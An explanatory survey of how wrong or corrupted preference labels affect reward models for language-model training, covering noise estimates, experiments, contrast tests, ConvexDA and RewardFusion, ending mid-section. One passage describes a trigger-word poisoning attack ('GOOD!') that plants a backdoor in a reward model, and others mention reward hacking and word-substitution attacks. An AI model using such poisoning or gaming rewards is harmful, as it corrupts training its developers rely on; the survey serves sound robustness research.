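# Training reward models to withstand corrupted preference data

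## Reward models and the ways their training data go wrong

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on qualities that nobody can spell out as a rule, such as tact or a good plot. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

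A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking one answer as better. Some labels are wrong, and a model fitted to them learns the errors too. The errors can then spread to the language model, because developers train it to earn high scores from the reward model. Researchers have tried to reduce the effect of these errors by training on a mix of tasks, rewording the training text, correcting or discarding suspect labels, and merging several reward models. How well these methods work depends on what is wrong with the data, and researchers use words like "noise" and "robustness" for quite different things.

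### From comparisons to a policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model, called the policy at this stage, against the reward model's scores.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how its preference pairs were made. The team took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and collected answers to each from two of 17 models. Three to five people independently compared the two answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and justified their rating in a sentence or two. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, dropped the pair if these were more than two points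 apart, and otherwise averaged them. They left ties out of reward model training. This produced about 40,000 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Wang and colleagues describe the first generation of preference datasets, including Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF, as the work of crowd-workers or volunteers with limited quality control.

Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce graded judgments to a binary signal, which removes the difference between a slight preference and an overwhelming one. The preferred answer may also be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one. Labels can come from a language model instead of people, and in mathematics a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

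To make the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. There are then two main ways to use the scores. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy as it is: the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is typically

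score(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the policy before this training began. The second term is a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting point. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, explain why drift is a danger. As the policy changes, it writes answers less and less like those in the preference data, and the scores become less reliable just where the policy is exploring. The policy can then collect high scores for bad answers, a failure known as reward hacking. Inconsistent labels are the other cause they name.

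### The loss, and what one wrong label does to it

Standard training rests on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P = σ(margin), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The margin is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. Only this difference matters; adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training then minimises, averaged over all pairs, the loss

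loss = −log σ(margin)

Suppose a reward model gives the better answer a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 1. The margin is 1, the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the label is flipped, the same scores give a margin of −1, a probability of 0.269 and a loss of 1.313. The slope of the loss drives the training update, and its size is one minus the predicted probability. That is 0.269 for the correct label, which widens the gap between the scores, and 0.731 for the flipped label, which pushes them about 2.7 times as hard in the wrong direction.

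The imbalance grows with the margin. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the source of the losses above, also lists those for a margin of 3, which are 0.049 for the correct label and 3.049 for the flipped one. At that margin, the flipped label's gradient is about twenty times as large as the correct label's. A wrong label therefore produces the largest gradients on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

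Correct labels counteract the wrong ones and normally outnumber them. If the data contain many near-identical pairs and a quarter of their labels are flipped, the two effects balance at a predicted probability of 0.75 for the better answer, a margin of about 1.1. The model still ranks the answers correctly, but by a smaller margin than clean labels would have produced. Real pairs are seldom near-identical, though, and a large model can instead memorise the wrong labels one by one. Several of the defences are designed to prevent this.

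### Four problems that are easy to confuse

A flipped label marks the worse of two answers as the better one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list the usual causes: tired or inattentive annotators, people without the expertise to judge, and language models that favour long but false answers. Software bugs can also flip labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, mentions a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that went unnoticed for months after release.

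In perturbed text, the judgment is right, but somebody has altered the wording or layout in a way that should not affect which answer is better. *reWordBench* (2025) applied such changes to an existing test set and found that changing the format of answers to mathematics problems could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes other alterations in the same benchmark, including putting quotation marks around the whole text and adding the comment "# bad" after each line of the better code. This problem usually appears when the model is in use, and it can appear even if every training label was correct.

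Contrast pairs, which are pairs of similarly worded prompts that need different answers, can expose a weakness in reward models even though the pairs contain no corruption. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other asks for those in additive models. "Cyan, magenta, and yellow" is right only for the first. Both answers are fluent, short and on topic, so a reward model can tell which belongs where only by relating the answer to the prompt. Shen and colleagues found that models with standard training scored close to chance on this test. The cause of this weakness may lie in uncorrupted data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies reward models that rely on surface cues which do predict the preferred answer in the training set,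 so cleaning the labels would not remove those cues.

Deliberate poisoning needs an attacker with access to the training data. Shen and colleagues altered 1% of the training examples by putting a trigger, such as the word "GOOD!", in front of a text and labelling that text "preferred". Afterwards a 7-billion-parameter model favoured texts with the trigger in about 86% of the test cases where it should not have. Its average accuracy on clean text fell only from 75.3% to 74.6%. The poisoned labels do much more harm than the same number of scattered flips would, because they all link the trigger to "preferred". Shen and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical, since most institutions guard their data. The defences discussed in the later sections mostly do not address it.

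### Kinds of noise, and how to measure the harm

The noise rate is the share of labels that are flipped, or the probability that a given label is flipped. Under uniform noise this probability is the same for every pair, while under sample-dependent noise it varies and is usually higher when the two answers are close in quality. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of how much that closeness varies. In one, the prompt asks for help setting up a running routine. One answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asks what kind of program the user has in mind. Ten reward models scored the two almost equally, with an average margin of 0.003. In another, the prompt asks for a singer's home address, and one answer refuses while the other complies. The average margin there is 9.16, so an annotator is more likely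 to mislabel the running pair.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) turns this into a formula for simulated annotators. The chance of a correct label is σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true difference in quality and β (unrelated to the penalty above) is how careful the annotator is. At β = 0 the labels are random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. With β = 1, 47.5% of labels are wrong when the gap is 0.1, but only 4.7% when it is 3. People seem to behave roughly this way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who repeated their comparisons after three days preferred the same option in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better", though the test covered only ten people and 75 comparisons.

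With β = 1, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Standard training therefore already allows for errors, provided they fall mainly on close calls and become less common as the gap widens. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen, so this allowance can be large. The loss does not allow for errors that are as common in clear cases as in close ones, or for close calls whose labels are all reversed rather than uncertain.

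Noise rates from different studies are not always comparable. Wu swaps the labels of a random share of pairs, so at 50% the labels carry no information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces a share of the labels with arbitrary ones, some of which will be right by chance. At 50%, half the original labels remain, and the model scored 0.757 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.532, about chance level, when every label was arbitrary.

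Studies often evaluate reward models by pairwise accuracy and average margin. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. The margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. If all of a model's margins shrink from 2 to 0.2, its accuracy stays the same, so accuracy alone can miss damage. In Wu's experiments, the average margin fell steadily as the number of flipped labels increased, while accuracy held up over much of the range. If all scores shrink in proportion, best-of-N still picks the same answer, but reinforcement learning gives a different result because the penalty for drifting from the starting model is larger relative to the scores. Errors in the test labels also distort accuracy, because they make even a perfect reward model appear to make mistakes.

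### Where a defence acts, and how researchers test it

Most defences change how the reward model is trained, by altering the mix of tasks, the text, the labels, or the weight that each pair carries in the loss. For example, ConvexDA, a method from Shen and colleagues, replaces a training example with a single reworded version. Other defences act when the system scores an answer. RewardFusion, also from Shen and colleagues, averages an answer's score with the scores of similar training examples, and a prediction ensemble combines the outputs of several reward models. A developer can add RewardFusion to a finished reward model without retraining it, but it adds computation to every score, and reinforcement learning requires a great many scores. Weight averaging merges several trained models into one by averaging their parameters, which takes more computation in training but adds none at scoring.

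The evidence for these methods comes from six kinds of test. Some researchers try to measure how many labels are wrong in unaltered public datasets, which is realistic but leaves the true labels unknown. Some run contrast tests, and some alter the text. Many flip a known share of the training labels and measure accuracy on clean ones, so they know exactly what went wrong, but they have to choose the noise themselves. Theorists prove what a method achieves under an assumed pattern of errors. A few studies test the effect on the policy by comparing the answers produced by best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

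A gain on one of these may not carry over to another. A model that is robust to rewording ignores a change of words, while a contrast test rewards it for reacting to one. A loss that corrects for flipped labels does not help when the labels are right and the model has learned a surface cue. ConvexDA and RewardFusion together raised the contrast scores by several points, but raised ordinary accuracy only from 75.6% to 75.9%. In one of Ramé and colleagues' best-of-N tests, the less accurate of two reward models picked the better summaries. In Wu's best-of-N test, a reward model trained on 50% flipped labels chose no better than a random draw, even though its own scores kept rising with N.

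Accuracy still has some value as a guide. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark built from new human prompts, reports that its accuracy scores correlate highly with reward models' performance in later use. But that correlation is across many models of very different quality, and Ramé's reversal between two similar models can hold alongside it. Most of the defences also involve comparing similar models, since their claimed gains over standard training are only a few points.

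## How much preference data is wrong, and what that does to standard training

Researchers can't directly measure how many labels in a preference dataset are wrong, because there is no answer key for which of two chatbot replies is better. They estimate the share either by using software to find labels inconsistent with the rest of the data or by checking how often people agree.

### Estimates for public datasets

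Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source program that searches datasets for probable labelling mistakes, on five widely used collections.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
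| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

Cleanlab finds probable labelling mistakes with a method from *Confident Learning* (2019). It compares each example's label in the dataset with the probabilities a classifier gives to every possible label. If an answer is labelled "bad", but the classifier gives "good" a probability at least as high as it typically does for answers labelled "good", the program counts the label as a probable mistake. It uses these counts to estimate how often one label was given in place of the other, and flags the most suspicious examples.

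A flag therefore means that a label conflicts with the classifier's prediction, and the prediction may be the one that is wrong. The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, not on the particular example. This assumption fits preference data poorly because people make more mistakes when two responses are similar in quality.

The jump from 6% to 39% probably comes largely from how the datasets record judgments. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF rate each answer separately, and Pan and colleagues converted those ratings into "high" or "low". HH-RLHF only records which of two answers won. Its 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu counts in it, which suggests that the program received single answers marked as winners or losers. A classifier given one answer has no information about the answer it was compared with, so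 a good answer that lost to a better one looks mislabelled, and so does a poor answer that beat a worse one. If so, 39% is not the share of flipped pairs in HH-RLHF. SHP, which consists of pairs of Reddit replies, probably has the same problem.

The low figures may be underestimates, because a classifier trained on systematically faulty labels can learn the fault and fail to flag it. Wu notes that correcting the scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the pairs, though the 6.1% is a share of single ratings, not pairs. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the three datasets with low rates as nearly clean when they test their method of discarding suspect labels.

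Another way to estimate the noise rate is to measure how often people agree. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite earlier reports of 76% human agreement with the labels of a summarisation dataset and 73% agreement between annotators on general instructions. For HH-RLHF, Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators, and takes this to imply a noise rate of 10–15%. That seems low, because if researchers and annotators made mistakes independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) mentions in passing that preference datasets may contain over 20% noisy labels.

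### Disagreement and error

These estimates all treat one answer as truly better and a dissenting label as a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checked this assumption using the individual judgments behind two datasets. Four people had judged each of 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five had judged each of 12,000 in HelpSteer2. A pair counted as divergent if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent.

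The team then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and factual errors or broken output in only 14% and 24%. In one pair, both answers respond to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. An annotator who prefers the short answer has not made a mistake, even if the other three prefer the long one.

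Developers usually reduce such judgments to a majority vote or an average before training, and the resulting reward models show little sign of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others the other. They found the same pattern with the Bradley-Terry loss. Defences that discard suspect labels may also remove minority tastes along with the errors, and this would look like an improvement on a test set built from majority votes.

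In simulated robotics, human labels can be checked against a programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted that reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. Random labels would have contradicted it about half the time, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain these rates. The annotators may have been judging the movements by a different standard.

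### Annotators who do not notice a wrong label

A developer could catch some flipped labels by asking annotators to check them, if annotators could recognise their own choices. Wu tested whether they can by using choice blindness, where people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. In the original psychology experiment, participants chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

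Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed only one of the two answers and asked why the participant had chosen it. On four of these pages, it was the answer the participant had rejected, shown under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

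Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, which means that they missed or ignored 91%. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none of their four swaps. The reasons they gave suggest that they were not all equally blind:

- In 42 cases, the reason described the swapped answer. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The participant then praised the "specific and accurate information" in an answer that called Lucifer a planet.
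- In 69 cases, the reason fitted the original choice, so the participant may have remembered it without noticing or mentioning that the text had changed.
- In 71 cases, the reason was too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it".

The 91% measures how often people failed to report a swap that the experimenter had made, not how often real labels are wrong. Professional annotation platforms also often keep both answers on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot. The participants' own choices matched the recorded HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign that labels are unreliable.

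Language models, which now supply many preference labels, had related problems. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they actually rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But the models could still read their earlier reasoning. When Wu had them give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false statement. Social pressure was more effective. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

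### Training on randomly flipped labels

Wu then trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. The test set of 8,552 pairs kept its original labels. One reward model was based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). Wu used five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

Accuracy fell slowly at first, by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, it had fallen by 17.4 points, to about chance. The average margin shrank much sooner. According to a curve Wu fitted to the results, it halved at 16.3% flips for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy falls more slowly than the margin because random flips pull the predicted probabilities towards one half but mostly leave them on the same side of it.

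These percentages include only the flips that Wu added. If 10–15% of the labels were already wrong, as Wu estimates, the margin halved at a total noise rate of about 23–26% for DeBERTa and 36–38% for Gemma. (The total is a little less than the sum of the two rates because flipping a wrong label corrects it.) Gemma may have tolerated more noise because it is larger, but the two models also differ in architecture, so this comparison can't show whether size was the reason.

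A small loss of accuracy can hide many changed rankings. With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical models.

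The models trained on flipped labels also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% and 20% of labels flipped, and 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50%, the scores were so compressed that the ordinary correlation dropped to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, reached 0.39. Labels carry no information about length when half of them are flipped, so the length bias must come mainly from the underlying model or the training process. Labeling mistakes can therefore strengthen a model's length bias even when the annotator doesn't share it.

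Shen, Sharma and Qin make the main case that standard training is already robust. They flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and the team concluded that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped.

That way of counting understates the damage, because guessing already gives 50%. A model that falls from 70% accuracy to 50% still keeps 71% of its accuracy. The lowest share kept, 78.9%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. If that model had started at 70%, it would have ended at about 55% and lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. By the same measure, the 4.5 points that Wu's model lost at 30% flips were about a quarter of its advantage. Standard training withstands random flips fairly well in most of these experiments,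 but flipping 30% of the labels still does substantial harm.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced labels in training data from HelpSteer2 with random ones instead of flipping them. The labels had seven levels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the score was 0.843 with the original labels. It fell to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters.

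Of the seven label levels, three favour each answer and one is a tie, so a random label reverses a preference only three times in seven. With half the labels random, about 21% of the preferences are reversed and another 7% become ties. The reward model used a loss designed for graded labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about standard training. More than half of the drop from 0.843 to 0.757 came from the reasoning category. The reasoning score fell from 0.804 to 0.619, then rose to 0.724 when even more labels were random, so chance probably contributed to the drop.

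In one test from the same work, every label moved up or down by one level. The score stayed at 0.846 despite a nominal noise rate of 100%. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it cannot reverse which answer is preferred.

### Flipping the close calls or the clear cases

All of these experiments corrupted labels at random. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the widest margins or those with the narrowest. Flipping the narrowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping the widest-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels after the narrowest-margin pairs were flipped, compared with 23% after the widest-margin pairs were flipped and 44% after half of all labels were flipped at random.

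This result is surprising because a flipped label produces the largest gradient on a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin. Wu argues that reward models learn the most from close calls. This is partly convincing, because once a model has learned a clear pair, a correct label on it changes very little, while close calls continue to affect the scores. But it does not explain why a model still performs so well when the labels on all of the clearest pairs are flipped. The finding needs replication because it comes from only one dataset and two small models.

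An earlier result also seems to conflict with it. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on the 20% of pairs with the lowest margins and got a better reward model, apparently because many of those labels had been wrong. Both results could be right if Wu's narrowest margins were close to zero and Wang's lowest were negative, meaning that Wang's reward models preferred the answer the label rejected.

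Wu's test is relevant to practice because real errors tend to fall on close calls, but it is harsher than ordinary carelessness. Wu reversed every label in the group, while an annotator who cannot tell two answers apart will still pick the better one about half the time. To get every label wrong, annotators would need a shared bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer of two similar answers even when it is slightly worse.

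### Whether standard training is already robust

Standard training is fairly robust to random label flips if the aim is to rank pairs correctly. It is much less robust if the aim is to preserve the size of the margins, or if the errors are concentrated on closely matched pairs. Its robustness to random flips may not extend to related methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a similar loss to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO's accuracy dropped rapidly as the share of flipped labels grew.

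Smaller margins can improve calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that average calibration error on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The model trained on the original labels was overconfident, and the noise reduced its confidence. Wu likewise found that highly confident correct predictions disappeared as more labels were flipped, while highly confident wrong ones did not become more common.

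Accuracy also counts a narrow mistake and a huge one equally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* compares a reward model trained the standard way with one trained on graded labels, both without added noise. The standard model made 433 errors on RewardBench, scoring the worse answer higher by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. The graded-label model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 points. Each model sets its own scale, so part of the difference in gap may only reflect a smaller overall range of scores. Still, reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the score, so a bad answer with a very high score is more dangerous than one that narrowly beats a good answer.

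Developers could detect some of this damage with better tests. Wu compared several models trained on flipped labels with several trained on the original ones, and could tell the groups apart even when only 10% of labels were flipped. However, this comparison requires a clean reference, which developers usually lack. Accuracy on clean text also gave little sign of the hidden behaviour that Shen and colleagues planted by poisoning 1% of the data.

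The small losses in accuracy also limit how much improvement a defence can show. In Wu's experiment, a method that completely undid the effect of 20% random flips would raise accuracy by only 2.5 points, and with 10% flips the gain would be less than one point. Any larger gain would have to come from something else, such as repairing errors already in the data.

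## Contrast tests of task mixing, ConvexDA and RewardFusion

A defence has much more room to improve accuracy on contrast tests than under random label flips. When Shen and colleagues introduced contrast tests in September 2023, reward models with standard training did little better than chance, while people got more than 80% right.

The same work proposed ConvexDA and RewardFusion and tested task mixing. A revised version appeared at ICLR 2024. None of the contrast experiments involves flipped labels, so gains in them are not direct evidence that a method resists labelling mistakes.

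### Building the contrast pairs

The team started from four public datasets in which people judged answers. StackExchange holds questions and answers from online help forums, WMT holds translations, RealSumm holds summaries of news articles, and Twitter holds paraphrases of short posts. Each prompt contains everything the answer depends on, such as the German sentence to translate or the article to summarise.

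The team found similar prompts with SimCSE, a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The team paired test prompts whose similarity was between 0.75 and 0.9, though an appendix gives 0.8 to 0.9 as an example range. Two prompts with a similarity above 0.9 may mean the same thing and deserve the same answer, while prompts below 0.75 have so little in common that the test becomes too easy.

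Each prompt keeps the answer that people preferred for it, so the procedure needs no new writing or labelling. In one translation pair, a German sentence reports that a tsunami in Indonesia killed at least 410 people, and the other reports that an earthquake in Central Sulawesi killed 410. In a summarisation pair, one article is about a woman who lost her home in a storm on Staten Island, and the other is about a Devon couple who had almost given up hope of having a child. Some pairs are much closer. Two Twitter posts announce that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in a draft, and each paraphrase would suit the other post almost as well.

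### Response consistency and instruction consistency

Call the two prompts A and B, and the preferred answers to them a and b. R(A, b) is the score that the reward model gives to answer b when the prompt is A. With N pairs of prompts, Shen and colleagues define two scores:

response consistency = (1/N) · Σ 1[ R(A, a) > R(A, b) ]

instruction consistency = (1/N) · Σ 1[ R(A, a) > R(B, a) ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Response consistency keeps the prompt fixed and compares the two answers. Instruction consistency keeps the answer fixed and compares the two prompts, which the team calls instructions. Random guessing gives 50% on both.

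Take the example of the primary colours, with invented scores:

| Prompt | "Cyan, magenta, and yellow" | "Red, green, and blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive colour models | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Additive colour models | 1.5 | 1.8 |

This reward model passes both response comparisons because it scores the right answer higher under each prompt. It passes only one of the two instruction comparisons. "Red, green, and blue" scores higher under its own prompt (1.8 against 0.9), but "cyan, magenta, and yellow" scores higher under the wrong prompt (1.5 against 1.2).

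This can happen because standard training only compares answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. If the reward model subtracted 0.6 from both scores in the bottom row, they would become 0.9 and 1.2, and it would pass all four comparisons. The loss would be the same, so standard training does not favour the better version.

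A model that passes both response comparisons must pass at least one of the instruction comparisons, because R(A, a) + R(B, b) is then greater than R(A, b) + R(B, a). It can still fail the other, so a reward model with perfect response consistency could have an instruction consistency of only 50%, counting both answers in each pair.

This would not harm best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt. It matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to pick the best examples from a large dataset.

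### Near-chance scores from standard training

The main experiments used LLaMA-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Shen and colleagues trained one reward model for each dataset with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. For StackExchange, they used a published reward model from another project, StackLLaMA, as the standard reward model.

Response consistency averaged 53.6%, ranging from 47.7% on RealSumm to 60.1% on Twitter, and instruction consistency averaged 49.4%. The same models ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly. The RealSumm result is the most striking, because a model could get the Staten Island and Devon example right just by matching the names in the article to those in the summary.

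The training data helps explain the low scores. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt and are usually on topic, so a reward model can learn to recognise a good answer while making little use of the prompt.

The arbitrary constant for each prompt may contribute to the poor instruction consistency, but it cannot be the whole explanation because it has no effect on response consistency, which was also close to chance. Changing the prompt did change the models' scores, though rarely in a useful way. A model that ignored the prompt completely would give an answer the same score under both prompts, and because a tie counts as a failure, its instruction consistency would be zero.

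For comparison, three authors judged 100 randomly chosen items, and their majority vote scored 82.8% on response consistency and 81.7% on instruction consistency. These are rough estimates from people who knew the benchmark well. With 100 items, sampling error alone would be about seven points either way. The number of items is also uncertain, because a reported score such as 82.1% for StackExchange cannot come from 100 items marked right or wrong. Still, these problems could not explain a gap of about 30 points.

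The human scores could also have been higher, since the judges could not look anything up. When Shen and colleagues let people use search engines and translation tools in the ICLR version, human scores rose to 96.3% and 96.1%. GPT-4 scored 95.5% and 96.0%. Most of the items therefore have a clear right answer. GPT-4 had an easier task than the reward models, though, because it saw both combinations of prompt and answer side by side, while a reward model scores each one separately.

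### Task mixing

Task mixing pools the training sets for the four tasks and fits one reward model to all of them, using the same loss. It is meant to let skills learned on one task help on another. For example, a model that learns to match a translation to its source might get better at matching a summary to its article.

With task mixing, response consistency was 53.0% and instruction consistency was 48.8%, compared with 53.6% and 49.4% for the separate models. Ordinary accuracy fell from 75.6% to 75.3%. RealSumm was the only dataset to improve on either consistency score. Its response consistency rose from 47.7% to 50.7%, which is still about chance.

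Shen and colleagues suggest that the four tasks have too little in common. A simpler explanation is that mixing does not change what the reward model has to learn. Every training pair still consists of two answers to one prompt, so mixing adds no examples of a good answer paired with the wrong prompt. The losses are small enough that a developer who wants one reward model instead of four might accept them, but this experiment gives no reason to mix tasks for robustness. It covers only one mixture of four narrow tasks, and later work has tried broader mixtures.

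### How ConvexDA chooses a rewording

ConvexDA is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training examples to give the model more variety. It works as follows:

1. A program makes five versions of a training pair by replacing words in the two answers with synonyms from WordNet or PPDB, which are databases of words and phrases with similar meanings. The prompt and the label stay the same.
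2. SimCSE turns the original and reworded answers into embeddings of 768 numbers.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data, reduces each embedding to two numbers, keeping as much of the variation as possible. Each version is now a point on a flat map.
4. The program finds the convex hull of the points, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them.
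5. One version at a corner of the hull replaces the original pair in the training set.

Suppose the five versions land at (0, 0), (4, 0), (5, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 2). The first four points are the corners of the convex hull, and (2, 2) lies inside it. ConvexDA discards the version at (2, 2) and keeps one of the other four. The reduction to two dimensions is necessary because five points in 768 dimensions would almost always all be corners, leaving nothing to discard.

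ConvexDA trains on one reworded pair, with its words intact. It does not blend examples, though its name can suggest that it does, because a convex combination is a weighted average. The average of these five points is (2.4, 1.8), which corresponds to no actual text.

Shen and colleagues give no rule for choosing among the corners. In the example, four versions qualify, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to decide which to use. It is also unclear how the embeddings of two answers become one point for the pair.

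The corners are said to be the most informative versions because they lie at the edges of the range of rewordings, but they may also be the versions whose meaning has changed the most. For example, a dictionary of synonyms can offer "primary election" for "primary", which would ruin an answer about primary colours. A method that prefers unusual versions could include more of these mistakes than a random choice would.

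ConvexDA's synonyms teach a reward model to ignore small changes of wording, so it is not obvious why they should help with contrast pairs. The team's explanation is that augmentation keeps the model from overfitting. A model that relies less on particular words in the answers may have to rely more on how the answers relate to the prompt, but no experiment tests this.

Rewording the answers would be a more natural test. Shen and colleagues ran six attacks that alter letters or words in the answers. The simplest keeps replacing words, retaining any change that lowers the preferred answer's score or raises the other answer's, until the ranking reverses. Accuracy fell as the number of changes grew, though larger models were more robust. But they attacked only reward models with standard training, so these results do not show whether ConvexDA protects against rewording.

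### ConvexDA compared with ordinary augmentation

Ordinary augmentation adds all the reworded versions to the training set instead of choosing one. Shen and colleagues compared the two methods on WMT, with three and with five versions of each example. Training time is relative to standard training.

| Method | Response consistency | Ordinary accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 56.4% | 78.0% | 1.00 |
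| Ordinary, three versions | 58.5% | 78.6% | 1.78 |
| ConvexDA, three versions | 58.4% | 78.5% | 1.54 |
| Ordinary, five versions | 60.0% | 79.1% | 1.89 |
| ConvexDA, five versions | 59.9% | 79.0% | 1.80 |

ConvexDA was 0.1 points behind ordinary augmentation in every comparison. The benefit therefore seems to come from rewording the text, while the geometry only saves time, about 13% with three versions and 5% with five compared with ordinary augmentation. ConvexDA still took 54% to 80% longer than standard training, which seems to conflict with the team's claim that it does not increase the total resources needed for training. Its training set is no larger than the original, so the extra time may come from creating and embedding the versions.

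The comparison lacks an important control, which is to pick one of the five versions at random. This would produce a training set of the same size without embeddings or hulls, and if it worked equally well, choosing corners of the hull would have no benefit. Response consistency rose from 58.4% to 59.9% when ConvexDA could choose from five versions instead of three, which weakly suggests that the choice matters, but one run on one dataset cannot rule out chance.

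### How RewardFusion adjusts a score

At scoring time, RewardFusion embeds the prompt and answer together, then searches the training data for examples with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The final score is an average of the reward model's scores for the new answer and for the examples found, weighted by similarity:

fused score = Σ sim(x) · R(x) / Σ sim(x)

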